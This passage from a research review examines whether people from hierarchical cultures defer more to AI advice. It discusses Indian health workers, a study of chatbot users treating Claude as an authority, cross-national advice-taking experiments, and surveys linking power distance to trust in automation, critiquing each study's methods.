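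The explanations make different predictions when the distrusted institution runs the AI. A woman might apply for a food subsidy at an office where clerks have asked her for bribes but software now makes the decisions. If she respects rank, the office's name on the decision should make her more willing to accept it. If distrust draws her to AI, the name should not make her more willing and may make her less so, because the people who wanted bribes may also control the software.

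| Comparison | Prediction if people respect rank | Prediction if people distrust the institution |
|---|---|---|
| The institution's AI and the same AI from an independent body | They accept the institution's AI more | They accept the institution's AI no more, and perhaps less |
| The institution's AI and a human official who works there | They accept both readily | They prefer the AI if they think officials cannot interfere with it |
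| People with the worst experience of the institution and everyone else | Experience makes little difference | Those with the worst experience are keenest on an independent AI |

The first comparison is the most direct test, and an Indian experiment on public and private AI comes close to it. But the comparison's result would be hard to interpret if people distrust only part of an institution. The woman may despise the clerks but think well of the ministry above them. A ministry seal could then reassure her that the clerks had no part in the decision, and her distrust of them would make her accept it more readily. An experimenter would have to ask participants exactly whom they distrust.

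Interviews brought this explanation to light, but they cannot settle which of the two is right. People do not always know why they accept something, and it is probably easier to tell a researcher that officials are corrupt than to admit to doing as one is told. Both explanations can also be true of the same person, who may believe that officials should be obeyed and that the current ones are corrupt. Kapania and colleagues interviewed only people in India, so they could not show whether people in a less hierarchical country would welcome AI just as warmly after equally bad treatment by officials.

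### Rural health workers and a diagnostic app

People who work for an institution, unlike those who apply to one, may have to use the AI that their superiors choose. Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *It cannot do all of my work*, interviewed 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. These workers are village women with basic medical training who go door to door, give advice and refer patients to clinics.

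None of the women had used a diagnostic AI, so each first watched a short video. In it, a health worker scans a sick baby with her phone, an app diagnoses pneumonia, and she gives the baby antibiotics. The script mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes. Some women saw a version in which the mother was enthusiastic about the app, and others saw one in which she was suspicious. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' answers.

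Seventeen of the 21 said they would trust the app. "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy," one explained. Many assumed that the machine knew more than they did. Several also expected an app that could diagnose pneumonia to diagnose other conditions, from the common cold to cancer. Some of this confidence was reasonable. One woman pointed out that she could feel a fever with her hand, but a machine could measure the exact temperature.

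Far fewer, six in all, said they would trust the app's diagnosis over their own if the two conflicted. Fifteen were sure they would recognize a wrong diagnosis, and said they would then rerun the test until it gave the result they thought was right. Only one considered that she might miss an error.

The women seem to have treated the app as equipment rather than as an authority to obey, much like the thermometers they had used to screen for COVID-19, which sometimes gave a false reading. A worker who repeats a scan until she likes the answer is relying on her own judgement, even though the app appears to confirm it. If the app stored only the final result, its records would show her agreeing with it every time, and a researcher who counted overrides might conclude that she was completely deferential.

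Okolo and colleagues are less confident that the women would catch the app's errors. They think workers who know so little about AI, and think so highly of it, are more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis than to challenge it. They may be right, but this is a prediction, since nobody in the study had a chance to do either. The interviews show only that the same person can trust a machine in general without giving way to it in a disagreement. In this group, general trust was nearly three times as common as giving way.

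Patients often doubted the women's diagnoses, and the women also thought that confirmation from a machine would make patients take them more seriously. Yet 19 of the 21 said that if the app and the health worker disagreed, patients would believe the health worker, whom they had known for years. Three said they would hide a disagreement from the patient for fear of losing the patient's trust.

Their relations with their own superiors give some support to the distrust explanation. Many complained that the government gave them heavy work and low pay and had no idea what they did all day. One recalled a paper register that went to a superior for approval and never came back, and she expected an app to keep such information forever. Part of the app's appeal for her was that it would protect her from her superiors. But the two videos differed only in the mother's attitude, so the study cannot show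 whether an order from the health ministry to use the app would have changed anyone's answer.

All 21 women said in their 2020 interviews that they knew nothing about artificial intelligence. The polling company Ipsos (2026) reported in July that 63 per cent of its Indian respondents fully trusted AI without needing to check its output, and that 80 per cent trusted it not to discriminate. Its 1,000 respondents were affluent people who answered online, so they do not represent India as a whole, let alone village health workers.

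### Chatbot users who place the AI above themselves

Records of real conversations avoid one weakness of interviews and polls, because the users are not answering a researcher's questions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

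They also measured four conditions that might make such harm more likely. One of these, authority projection, is the extent to which a user places the AI above themselves in a hierarchy. The table gives the researchers' levels and examples, with the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or an equal | The user rejects a suggestion and explains why | Nearly all |
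| Mild | Occasionally as an authority on some subject | "you're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | Regularly as a better judge than themselves | "you know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a ruler, parent or god | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

The coding rules depend on what users explicitly write. A statement counts if it could be rephrased as "your judgment supersedes mine". Asking what to do twenty times does not count unless the user also expresses the idea that the AI knows better. Following the AI's advice on major decisions without question does not count either, because the researchers classed that as delegating action and measured it separately. The rules also exclude politeness and the common trick of telling a chatbot to act as an expert lawyer.

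There were too many conversations for a person to read, so a small language model first removed those that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical ones, which left about 7 per cent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest. To check its ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on the study's seven scales. The model's rating matched the person's in 74 per cent of cases and was within one level of it in 96 per cent.

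The severe level was more than twice as common as the moderate one, which is odd because fewer users should have reached the extreme if they slid gradually from respect into submission. The severe level probably included something other than strong deference. One group of severe conversations was about users calling the AI "Master", but it included role-play and cases where a phrase such as "Problem solved, my master" only appeared in computer code or in the AI's own replies.

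Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 flagged conversations, all moderate or severe, by the role the user gave the AI. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. The second most common was servant, where the user gave orders rather than deferring to the AI. The model flagged these conversations even though the rules excluded them, so serious self-subordination is probably even rarer than the table suggests.

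### What happened in those conversations

Users who placed the AI above themselves (authority projection) were more likely to be in conversations with a potential for harm. Among conversations where that potential was at least moderate, Sharma and colleagues found more frequent signs that the user had adopted a false belief or done something they regretted at higher levels of authority projection. Of the four conditions, authority projection and emotional attachment to the AI had the strongest links.

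In typical cases of regret, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say it had been a mistake. The researchers' summary includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs of regretted or similarly misaligned actions appeared in only 0.018 per cent of all conversations, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent.

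In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got approving ratings more often than average. Approval fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but not where they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false.

None of this shows that placing the AI above oneself causes harm. A person in a crisis may be more likely both to call a chatbot wise and to send a message they later regret. Someone might also start calling the AI a mentor only after following its advice for an hour and being pleased with it. And the same model used the same text to rate both the user's deference and the potential for harm, so an emotional conversation could have raised both ratings.

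The records also don't show most of what users did next, so someone who obeyed the AI and never mentioned it again looks the same as someone who closed the window and ignored the advice.

### Why the chat records cannot test the cultural claim

Sharma and colleagues analyse their results by topic and over time, but not by country or by how far users accept hierarchy. Even a breakdown by country would support only rough comparisons. A country that supplied 5 per cent of the conversations would have about 75,000. At the overall rates, only about 19 of these would be severe cases, and chance alone could easily make that 11 or 28. About 430 would be mild, enough to compare countries, but the mild level includes people who simply call the AI an expert on one subject.

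Language would be a further difficulty, because the researchers checked the ratings only on English conversations. In some languages, ordinary courtesy requires speakers to lower themselves or raise the person they are addressing. Under the rules, the model should ignore politeness, but nobody tested whether it can distinguish politeness from submission in other languages. The summary of the severe cases includes the phrase "may this subordinate ask", which might be real submission, a game or an old-fashioned courtesy. If hierarchical societies use more such expressions, the count could be higher there even if people follow the AI no more readily.

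The measure would also miss the behaviour that matters most for the hypothesis. A user who takes advice as an order may just ask what to do and then do it, and that user counts as "none" under the coding rules. Comparing rates of authority projection in India and the United States would therefore neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis.

The study also did not vary the label, since everyone used the same company's product under the same name. Sharma and colleagues recommend follow-up user interviews and randomized trials, and a trial could vary both the label and the country.

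## Experiments comparing people from different countries

An experiment can show whether advice changed people's decisions if researchers record what participants thought before they saw the advice and what they chose afterwards. Interviews and chat logs seldom show this. Running the same task in two countries then shows where people shift more toward the advice. Such comparisons are scarce, and the review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes cultural variations in trust as poorly understood and recommends more replication across cultures.

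It makes sense to start with how people in different countries treat advice in general. If Chinese people follow everybody's advice more than Germans do, then finding that they also follow a machine's advice more would not show that they treat machines differently from other advisers.

### Chinese and German students estimate rainfall

*The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) reports the most careful comparison. In the experiment, 142 Chinese and 149 German university students imagined that they were meteorologists. For each of 12 regions, a student saw either three or six imperfect measurements of annual rainfall and estimated the true amount. The student then saw the estimate of a colleague who had different but equally precise measurements, and gave a final answer. The colleague also had either three or six measurements, and the student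 knew how many. The ten most accurate students in each country won a bonus.

Schultze and Chen used the rainfall task to avoid a flaw in the only earlier study of this kind that they knew of, a comparison of French and Japanese students by Mercier and colleagues (2012). Some of the questions in that study were about Western culture, such as the year Marilyn Monroe died, and the Japanese students' first answers were much less accurate. People take more advice on questions they find hard, so the Japanese students had a good reason to take more. The rainfall task requires only some idea of how to average numbers. The Chinese and German students did this about equally well, as their first estimates were on average equally close to the mean of the measurements they saw.

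The Chinese students gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 (standard deviation 0.17) and the Germans 0.37 (standard deviation 0.15), on the scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The difference is a little under half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen German would give the advice more weight than a randomly chosen Chinese student nearly four times in ten.

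Most of the gap came from averaging. The Chinese students most often settled halfway between their own estimate and the colleague's, while the Germans most often kept their first answer. People who treat advice as an order should adopt it outright, so averaging does not look like obedience. Ignoring the advice completely and copying it completely together accounted for 27 per cent of trials in China and 29 per cent in Germany. Since the Chinese students ignored it less often, they may have copied it slightly more often.

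Both groups gave the colleague's advice too little weight, but the Chinese students came closer to the most accurate weight. If a student has *m* measurements and the colleague has *n*, that weight is *n* / (*m* + *n*), which averages 0.5 over the 12 regions.

But the Chinese students were worse at telling good advice from bad. When the colleague had six measurements instead of three, the ideal weight on the colleague's advice rose by 17 percentage points, while the Germans raised theirs by 9 points and the Chinese students by 5. When the students themselves had six measurements instead of three, the ideal weight fell by 17 points, while the Germans lowered theirs by 4 and the Chinese students did not detectably change theirs. Someone who defers to an adviser regardless of the evidence would show this insensitivity, but so would someone who averages the two estimates out of habit.

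### Power distance or collectivism?

Schultze and Chen chose China and Germany because the two countries differ in collectivism, the priority people give to the group over the individual. In their interpretation, German students ignored advice because they wanted to protect their autonomy, and Chinese students compromised because their culture values harmony.

They doubt that power distance had much to do with it, although Hofstede scored China at 80 and Germany at 35. The adviser was a colleague of equal standing. The instructions also stated that the colleague was fictional and that a computer was imitating the average participant, which makes this an odd baseline for human advice. The study did not vary the adviser's authority, and the adviser had very little.

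Schultze and Chen mention one way in which power distance could have affected the results. The Chinese students may have felt obliged to work harder for the experimenter, and averaging two numbers takes more effort than leaving the first one alone. Schultze and Chen think this unlikely, because the task was short and accuracy was rewarded. If it did happen, the students were deferring to the experimenter, not to the source of the advice. Uncertainty avoidance, on which Germany scores higher than China, could also explain the results. People who dislike ambiguity may deal with two conflicting estimates by discarding one.

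The older French and Japanese results look more like obedience, since the Japanese students took more advice mainly by adopting it outright. But France scores higher than Japan on Hofstede's power distance index, at 68 to 54. If the difference was cultural at all, it was the opposite of what power distance would predict. The harder questions are probably a better explanation.

A meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues (2023) found no significant relationship between a country's individualism and how much advice its people take. Schultze and Chen reply that the pooled studies used such different tasks that a cultural effect could easily be missed. Average weights on advice range from below 0.20 to almost 0.80 in published German studies, and from 0.24 to 0.65 in Chinese ones. Their reply is fair, but it also means that the task and the adviser can matter far more than the 0.07 difference between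 the two countries.

### Robots that recommend and robots that hint

Rau, Li and Li (2009) ran one of the first experiments of this kind with a machine as the adviser. A robot made from Lego parts gave recommendations, either explicitly or implicitly, to 16 Chinese and 16 German students. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020), a review of 50 studies on culture and robots, reports that the Chinese students preferred the implicit style more than the Germans did, found the robot more likeable and trustworthy, and were more likely to accept implicit recommendations.

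These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. With 16 people in each group, an experiment would detect a gap as large as the one in the rainfall study only about one time in five. A small experiment that does find a significant difference also tends to overestimate it, because only an unusually large observed difference can be significant in a sample that small.

Wang, Rau and colleagues (2010), in *When in Rome*, compared Chinese and American participants in a much larger experiment, with 320 people in 160 teams according to Lim and colleagues. The teams planned an environmentally friendly chicken cooperative for a university campus. Li, Rau and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of communication styles on acceptance of recommendations in intercultural collaboration*, reused the task in a later experiment with human advisers, which illustrates how it works. Participants in the later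 experiment made six choices, including the breed of chicken, the type of soil and the lighting, then received recommendations and chose again. An explicit adviser wrote "I think we should choose" one option and gave a reason. An implicit adviser only pointed out what problem an option would cause. Li and colleagues measured how often participants switched when their first choice differed from the recommendation.

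Wang and colleagues found that Chinese participants had more negative attitudes to robots and relied less on a robot's advice than Americans did. This result contradicts the prediction that people from hierarchical countries follow machines more, since China's power distance score is twice that of the United States. The Chinese participants also responded relatively better than the Americans to a robot that hinted at its advice.

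Later accounts disagree about whether the Chinese participants were more influenced by an implicit robot than the Americans were. Li and colleagues write that they changed their decisions more often, while Lim and colleagues write that Chinese students were less likely to heed the robot whatever its style. Rau worked on both the original experiment and the paper by Li and colleagues, which gives their version some weight, but the two accounts agree only on the relative preference for hints.

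The Chinese participants' preference for hints fits poorly with the hypothesis. Explicit advice, such as "I think we should choose this one", is closer to an order than a remark about a possible problem is. If Chinese participants had tended to hear the robot's advice as an order, explicit advice should have worked on them at least as well as hints.

This could be consistent with power distance if people ranked the robot below themselves. A manager who takes hierarchy seriously may accept a tactful hint from a junior but resent being told what to do. Power distance would then make people resist a robot that speaks too plainly, and obey a machine only if they ranked it above themselves. This is speculation, because neither Rau, Li and Li nor Wang and colleagues varied the robot's rank or authority. But because it is possible, the hypothesis makes no clear prediction about a machine until someone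 has established where people rank it.

The preference for hints also appeared in Li and colleagues' experiment with human advisers, where Chinese participants rated implicit advisers more favourably than Americans and Germans did. Korean participants accepted explicit recommendations more often than Chinese participants, so the difference is not simply between East and West. Each condition had only about eight people, and the Americans, Germans and Koreans were all exchange students who had chosen to live in China. *Responsiveness to robots* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2009) reports an even earlier experiment in which Chinese participants were more responsive to implicit robots, but it included nobody from another country.

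In another robot experiment in the review by Lim and colleagues, Evers and colleagues compared 67 Americans with 68 Chinese participants and told some of them that the assistant belonged to their own group. The Americans said they trusted the assistant more than the Chinese participants did and would comply with it more, whether it was a robot or a human. This agrees with the finding that Chinese participants relied less on the robot, but it suggests that their reluctance extended to unfamiliar assistants in general. Again, the researchers did not vary how much authority the assistant had.

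Andrist and colleagues came closer to doing so. They compared 48 Americans with 48 Lebanese participants and varied how much a robot knew and how skilfully it spoke. Lebanese participants were more likely than Americans to comply with a robot that spoke skilfully, and less likely to comply with one that knew a lot but spoke poorly. Hofstede gave the Arab countries, including Lebanon, a single high power distance score, so this is roughly the interaction the hypothesis predicts, in which a sign of expertise counts for more in the more hierarchical country.

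The experiment is still not a close test of the hypothesis. Skilful speech may persuade people because they enjoy it or find it easier to follow, rather than because it marks the speaker as an expert. The robot that knew a lot was a better example of expert power, and it did relatively better with the Americans. The experiment also did not test legitimate power, because the robot had no official position.

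Lim and colleagues report small samples and inconsistent methods throughout this literature. One of the 50 studies they reviewed compared one Japanese participant with one Chinese participant.

### Indian and OECD participants choose between experts

In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) put people in charge of a simulated drone that had to either rescue people or stop a terrorist attack. They recruited 302 participants in India and 351 in countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About three quarters of the OECD participants lived in Europe and most of the rest in North America. Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert. They had 30 seconds to choose among three options, weighing the number of lives at stake against the chance of success.

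The researchers measured trust, responsibility and reliance separately, and the results differed across the three. The averages below are calculated from the published regression coefficients. The bottom row assumes equal numbers of rescue and defence missions.

| | India, AI expert | India, human expert | OECD, AI expert | OECD, human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the expert's ability | 5.22 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.14 |
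| Trust in the expert's morals | 4.99 | 5.64 | 4.35 | 4.98 |
| Responsibility of the expert (1 to 7) | 4.49 | 5.10 | 2.60 | 4.30 |
| Recommendations followed | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

In the trust ratings, Indian participants considered the AI less capable than the human expert, while OECD participants considered it more capable. Indian participants also rated the AI's ability lower than OECD participants did. Both groups had more trust in the human's morals. These results don't suggest that the Indian participants were especially in awe of the AI. In an older survey by Homburg and Merkle, which Agrawal and colleagues describe, Indian participants did rate the humanoid robot Pepper as more trustworthy and more expert than Americans and Germans did, but they only saw a picture of the robot and had nothing at stake in their ratings.

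Responsibility produced the largest difference between the samples. Indian participants held the AI expert much more responsible for the outcome than OECD participants did, and also its programmers (4.87 against 3.56) and its sellers (4.72 against 3.62). Yet they rated their own responsibility about as high as the OECD sample did (5.85 against 5.95). This counts against seeing them as people who follow orders and blame whoever gave them, since such people should also feel less responsible themselves. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that in a collectivist culture everyone involved shares the responsibility, perhaps including the AI. Their abstract's claim that Indians assigned equal responsibility to the human and AI experts is slightly too strong, since they rated the human 0.61 points higher.

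Reliance hardly differed between the two samples. Participants in both followed a little over half of the recommendations, and it made no difference whether a human or an AI gave them. Agrawal and colleagues report only one difference, between rescue and defence missions, but they contradict themselves about which type of mission had higher reliance.

The study's measure of reliance on AI was too crude to rule out an effect of culture. The experts recommended the surest option half the time and the option with the highest expected value the other half. Someone who always picked the surest option without reading the advice would have matched it 50 per cent of the time, and the observed rates are barely higher. Because participants did not record a choice before seeing the recommendation, the study can't distinguish people who changed their minds from people who already agreed.

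The samples differed in many ways besides nationality. All the Indians came from one recruitment website, Mechanical Turk, and all the OECD participants from another, Prolific. The Indians were on average ten years older, 24 per cent were women (compared with 58 per cent of the OECD participants), and 81 per cent had studied mathematics (compared with 36 per cent). Adjusting for such characteristics left the differences in trust and responsibility largely intact. But no adjustment can separate the effect of the website from that of nationality, because each website supplied only one of the samples.

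Both advisers were called "experts", but the study did vary something close to authority. For some participants the expert only advised, while for others the expert made the decision and the participant could overrule it. If people who accept hierarchy are more reluctant to overrule a decision than to reject advice, the gap between the samples should have been wider in the second arrangement. Agrawal and colleagues pooled the two arrangements in their analysis of reliance, so their results omit the experiment's most relevant comparison.

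### Why two countries cannot isolate power distance

Adding a third country helps only a little. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, reports experiments in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. It argues that people in high power distance societies expect authority figures to be competent and well-meaning, and so watch them less closely for mistakes. This implies less monitoring of automation only if people regard the automation as an authority figure. The target-detection experiment varied the automation's reliability and the participants' workload, but not the automation's authority. The results broadly agreed with ten cultural hypotheses, but these drew on several of Hofstede's dimensions and on a separate theory that sorts cultures by whether they stress dignity, face or honour. Each country represented a different type in that theory, so any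 difference that fits power distance may have come from those types instead.

A study of two countries has a sample of two countries, however many people take part. China and Germany differ in power distance, but also in collectivism, uncertainty avoidance, income, schooling and the kinds of software people use. Comparing only these two countries cannot separate the effects of these differences on advice-taking. Recruiting another thousand students in each country would give a more precise estimate of the gap in advice-taking but would not show what causes it.

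An invented example shows how easily a gap could arise by chance. Suppose that countries' true average weights of advice have a standard deviation of 0.05, for reasons unrelated to power distance. About one pair of countries in three would then differ by at least 0.07, the gap between the Chinese and German students. The usual significance test does not account for this, because the two groups of students surely differ and the test only checks whether they do.

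A better design would choose countries that score high on either power distance or collectivism and low on the other. The two usually go together, but Hofstede's original scores include exceptions. The table gives the power distance score first and the individualism score second.

| | Individualist | Collectivist |
|---|---|---|
| *High power distance* | France (68, 71) | China (80, 20) |
| *Low power distance* | Germany (35, 67) | Costa Rica (35, 15) |

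A study could compare Chinese students with students from France and Costa Rica. The French students should behave like the Chinese students if acceptance of hierarchy makes people take more advice, and the Costa Rican students should do so if collectivism does. Schultze and Chen's task would suit such a study well, since it needs only pencil, paper and secondary-school mathematics.

With four countries, a pattern could still be a coincidence, caused by something peculiar to French schools, for example. Researchers would need about 29 countries to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a country-level correlation of 0.5 between power distance and advice-taking, at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Testing the hypothesis would also require both a plain-label group and an official-label group in each country. At 100 people per group, that comes to 5,800 participants, and sampling error within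 each country would push the number higher.

Varying the label within each country would cancel out any general readiness to accept recommendations, including readiness that comes from the choice of recruitment website, but not anything that changes how people respond to the label itself. For example, distrust of institutions could weaken the effect of an official label more in some countries than in others. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, lists such distrust among the reasons people fail to use AI that would help them.

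## Studies measuring each person's acceptance of hierarchy

Studies that measure power distance belief, each person's acceptance of hierarchy, avoid many of the problems of comparing nations, but their findings so far conflict. Sheetal (2024) reports in *Cultural Antecedents of Trust in AI* that higher power distance is associated with more trust in AI. Fan and Liu (2022) argue in *Exploring the role of AI algorithmic agents* that it makes people resist an algorithm that decides for them.

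The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Sheetal measured trust in AI and support for it, while Fan and Liu asked people to rate purchases, so neither measured compliance.

### A model that predicts trust in AI

Abhishek Sheetal, a management researcher at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, looked for values that might explain why some countries are more open to AI than others. In an international survey, Japan and South Korea were the least open, the United States and Australia were in the middle, and China was the most open of the major economies. He trained a deep learning model to predict countries' trust in AI from 554 values held by 153,828 people. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.88, and respect for authority, which he treats as a key component of power distance, contributed most to them. In four further studies, some correlational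 and some experimental, he found that higher power distance was associated with greater trust in AI and more support for it. He presented the project at several Chinese universities in 2024, including in the talk described in Peking University's *A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI* (2024).

The meaning of the 0.88 depends on how Sheetal tested the model. Everyone in a country has the same trust score, so a model trained on thousands of Japanese answers can learn to identify Japanese respondents, perhaps from questions about religion, and then repeat Japan's score. It would predict very well without having learned anything about why that score is low. Testing the model only on countries excluded from its training would prevent this, but Sheetal does not specify in his summaries whether he did so.

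As in the two-country experiments, the number of countries matters more than the number of people. If there were 50 countries, and the 554 values were unrelated to trust in AI and to each other, the strongest correlation between any one value and trust would still typically be about 0.44 by chance.

Real values overlap, which makes the ranking less stable. A common way to rank predictors is to shuffle the answers about one value among the respondents and see how much worse the predictions get. If respect for authority and religious belief rise and fall together across countries, the model can use either to make its predictions, and chance differences in training may determine which ranks higher. A high rank also doesn't show that a value causes trust. Sheetal's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning-based Quantitative Grounded Theory* (2024), therefore describes the method's results as likely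 explanations that researchers can test.

In his thesis, Sheetal used the method to find that optimism about humanity's future predicts ethical behaviour and that belief in hard work predicts attitudes to income inequality. Follow-up studies supported both findings. Either the method is very good at finding real predictors or the follow-up tests are fairly easy to pass. In another of his talks, *A case study of adopting machine learning based framework for management research* (2024), he warned of a reproducibility crisis in research that uses AI for analysis.

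Power distance also matches trust in AI only partly among the countries that prompted the project. China scores high on Hofstede's index, at 80, and has the most trust in AI, but Japan scores higher than the United States (54 versus 40) and trusts AI less. These countries may rank differently on respect for authority in surveys than on the index. If so, respect for authority, the model's best predictor, is not quite the same as power distance.

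The four follow-up studies may be the most valuable part, since an experiment on individuals could show that accepting hierarchy causes trust. Sheetal's summaries give the direction of the results but no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to rely on them much. He also does not mention varying whether the AI had an official label.

### Trust in automation, and what people do with it

A questionnaire study found almost no link between power distance and trust in automation. In *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 120 students in each of three countries. The students filled in a 32-item scale of general trust in automation and a scale that scores individuals on three of Hofstede's dimensions.

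| | Average power distance | Average trust in automation | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.73 | 3.69 | 0.003 |
| Taiwan | 1.96 | 3.53 | −0.113 |
| Turkey | 1.56 | 3.33 | 0.206 |

Across all 360 students the correlation was 0.077, which does not differ significantly from zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.18, so any overall relationship is probably weak.

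Only the Turkish correlation was significant. Chien and colleagues take it to mean that Turkish participants were more likely to trust automation if their organisation encouraged its use. That would be close to the effect of an official label, but the trust scale asked about automation in general and the correlation doesn't involve any organisation. The correlation could also be due to chance, which would produce at least one this strong among three countries about 7 per cent of the time.

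The Turkish students also had the lowest power distance scores of the three groups, although Hofstede's index ranks Turkey highest. Every group averaged below 2 on a scale that goes up to 5. So few students accepted hierarchy that the survey could easily have missed a relationship that appears only among people who do.

Even a solid correlation between acceptance of hierarchy and trust in AI would be weak evidence about compliance. Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust from trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, and experiments support the distinction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were ready to rely on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so what they said accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in what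 they did. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people's beliefs about such systems were more closely related to how often they asked for advice than to how far they relied on the advice they received. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI.

If power distance belief affects compliance only through trust, multiplying the Turkish correlation of 0.206 by the 0.425 correlation between stated and actual reliance suggests a weak correlation of about 0.09 between the belief and compliance. Researchers would need roughly a thousand people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. But the hypothesis also allows for a more direct effect, since someone who takes a recommendation as an order may follow it without trusting it, and surveys of trust would not detect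 this.

People's reactions to machines could also affect how much they accept hierarchy. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* describes three experiments from which the researchers concluded that the threat of robots can nudge people towards preferring more hierarchical arrangements. People who feel threatened by robots presumably trust them less, so this effect would tend to hide a positive link between accepting hierarchy and trusting machines.

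### Power distance and speed in a visual search

*The Impact of Cultural Values on Human-AI Collaboration in a Decision-Making Task* (Schwanz, Lui and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people did as well as what they said. The study recruited 103 people at a university in the American Midwest, 81 per cent of them South Asian. Participants looked at a set of small squares and diamonds and decided which there were more of. In most trials, they had to ignore a larger square or diamond surrounding the small shapes. Each person did 1,155 trials, some with no AI, some with an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time and some with one that was right 60 per cent. A blue circle on the screen showed the AI's answer and its confidence level.

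People who scored higher on power distance answered faster, by 0.07 or 0.08 seconds per point on the scale, both with no AI and with the more accurate of the two AIs. With the less accurate AI, the relationship was not significant. Schwanz and colleagues suggest that these people may have viewed the more accurate AI as an authority figure and relied on it to decide more accurately and efficiently.

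The results don't support this explanation. Power distance was unrelated to accuracy, and it predicted speed about equally well when there was no AI to defer to. The contrast with the less accurate AI is also weak evidence, because the significant results had p values between 0.02 and 0.04, so slightly smaller effects would not have been significant.

Participants averaged 93 per cent correct in every condition, better than either AI, so deferring to the AI would have been a mistake. Copying it on one answer in five, chosen at random, would have lowered a participant's score to about 90 per cent with the better AI and 86 per cent with the worse one. Average scores did not drop like this, so participants in general can't have copied the AI much, unless they did so mainly when they were unsure.

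Schwanz and colleagues connect their result with a study by Chi and colleagues (2023), in which people higher in power distance expected more of AI and were less tolerant of unreliable AI. This is a sensible attitude toward an expert, but it fits less well with the idea that people obey a machine because of its rank, since that kind of obedience should depend less on the machine being right.

### Algorithms that decide for the customer

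Fan and Liu's evidence against the hypothesis comes from three online experiments in China, with 160, 170 and 180 participants. Each participant read about an algorithm with one of three levels of autonomy. The algorithm carried out the customer's instructions, assisted the customer, or decided in the customer's place, a role Fan and Liu call a "dictatorial substitute". Participants rated the quality of the resulting decision and their satisfaction with it. Fan and Liu call these ratings "purchase decisions", although participants only read a scenario. The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

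| Scenario | Carries out instructions | Assists | Decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News platform | 4.25 | 5.63 | 4.58 |
| Household robot | 4.25 | 5.51 | 5.21 |
| Shopping guide | 2.98 | 5.59 | 5.06 |

As predicted, the assistant came first every time. But the algorithm that decided alone always beat the one that only followed instructions. If customers had mainly worried about losing control, the algorithm that followed instructions should have done better.

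Fan and Liu's third experiment included power distance. They argue that people high in power distance have a strong sense of status and prefer to decide for themselves, so an algorithm that takes over makes them feel less competent. They predicted that greater autonomy would raise self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability) and ratings of the purchase less for these people than for people low in power distance. To create high power distance, they had participants imagine being a company manager, while the low power distance group imagined being an employee. They then asked participants how much power they felt they had, to check that the exercise had worked.

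The experiment shows how imagined rank affects people's reactions to an algorithm, but it does not manipulate power distance belief, which is a person's acceptance of inequality, whatever their own rank. An employee with very little power may think that staff should obey without question, while a manager with plenty of power may dislike hierarchy and consult everybody.

The results supported the prediction about self-efficacy. Participants who imagined being employees felt more competent when the algorithm was more autonomous, but its autonomy made no reliable difference to how competent those who imagined being managers felt.

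The prediction about ratings did not hold in the main regression, where the interaction between autonomy and imagined rank was 0. Fan and Liu count it as supported because they report an interaction of −0.060 in a further analysis that held self-efficacy constant. But they report a positive t value for it, 3.173, so one of the two signs must be wrong. A positive interaction fits the other results better. The indirect effect through self-efficacy was −0.058, so a direct effect of +0.060 would bring the total to about zero, as in the main regression, while a direct effect of −0.060 would bring it to about −0.12. If the interaction is positive, participants who imagined being managers liked the autonomous algorithm slightly more than their sense of competence alone would predict, the reverse of what Fan and Liu claim.

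### Feeling powerful and accepting AI services

Ren and Hu (2026), in *Feeling powerful and less emotional*, used nearly the same exercise on the same Chinese recruitment website and concluded that imagining oneself as the boss makes people more willing to accept AI. They more accurately describe the exercise as creating a sense of power.

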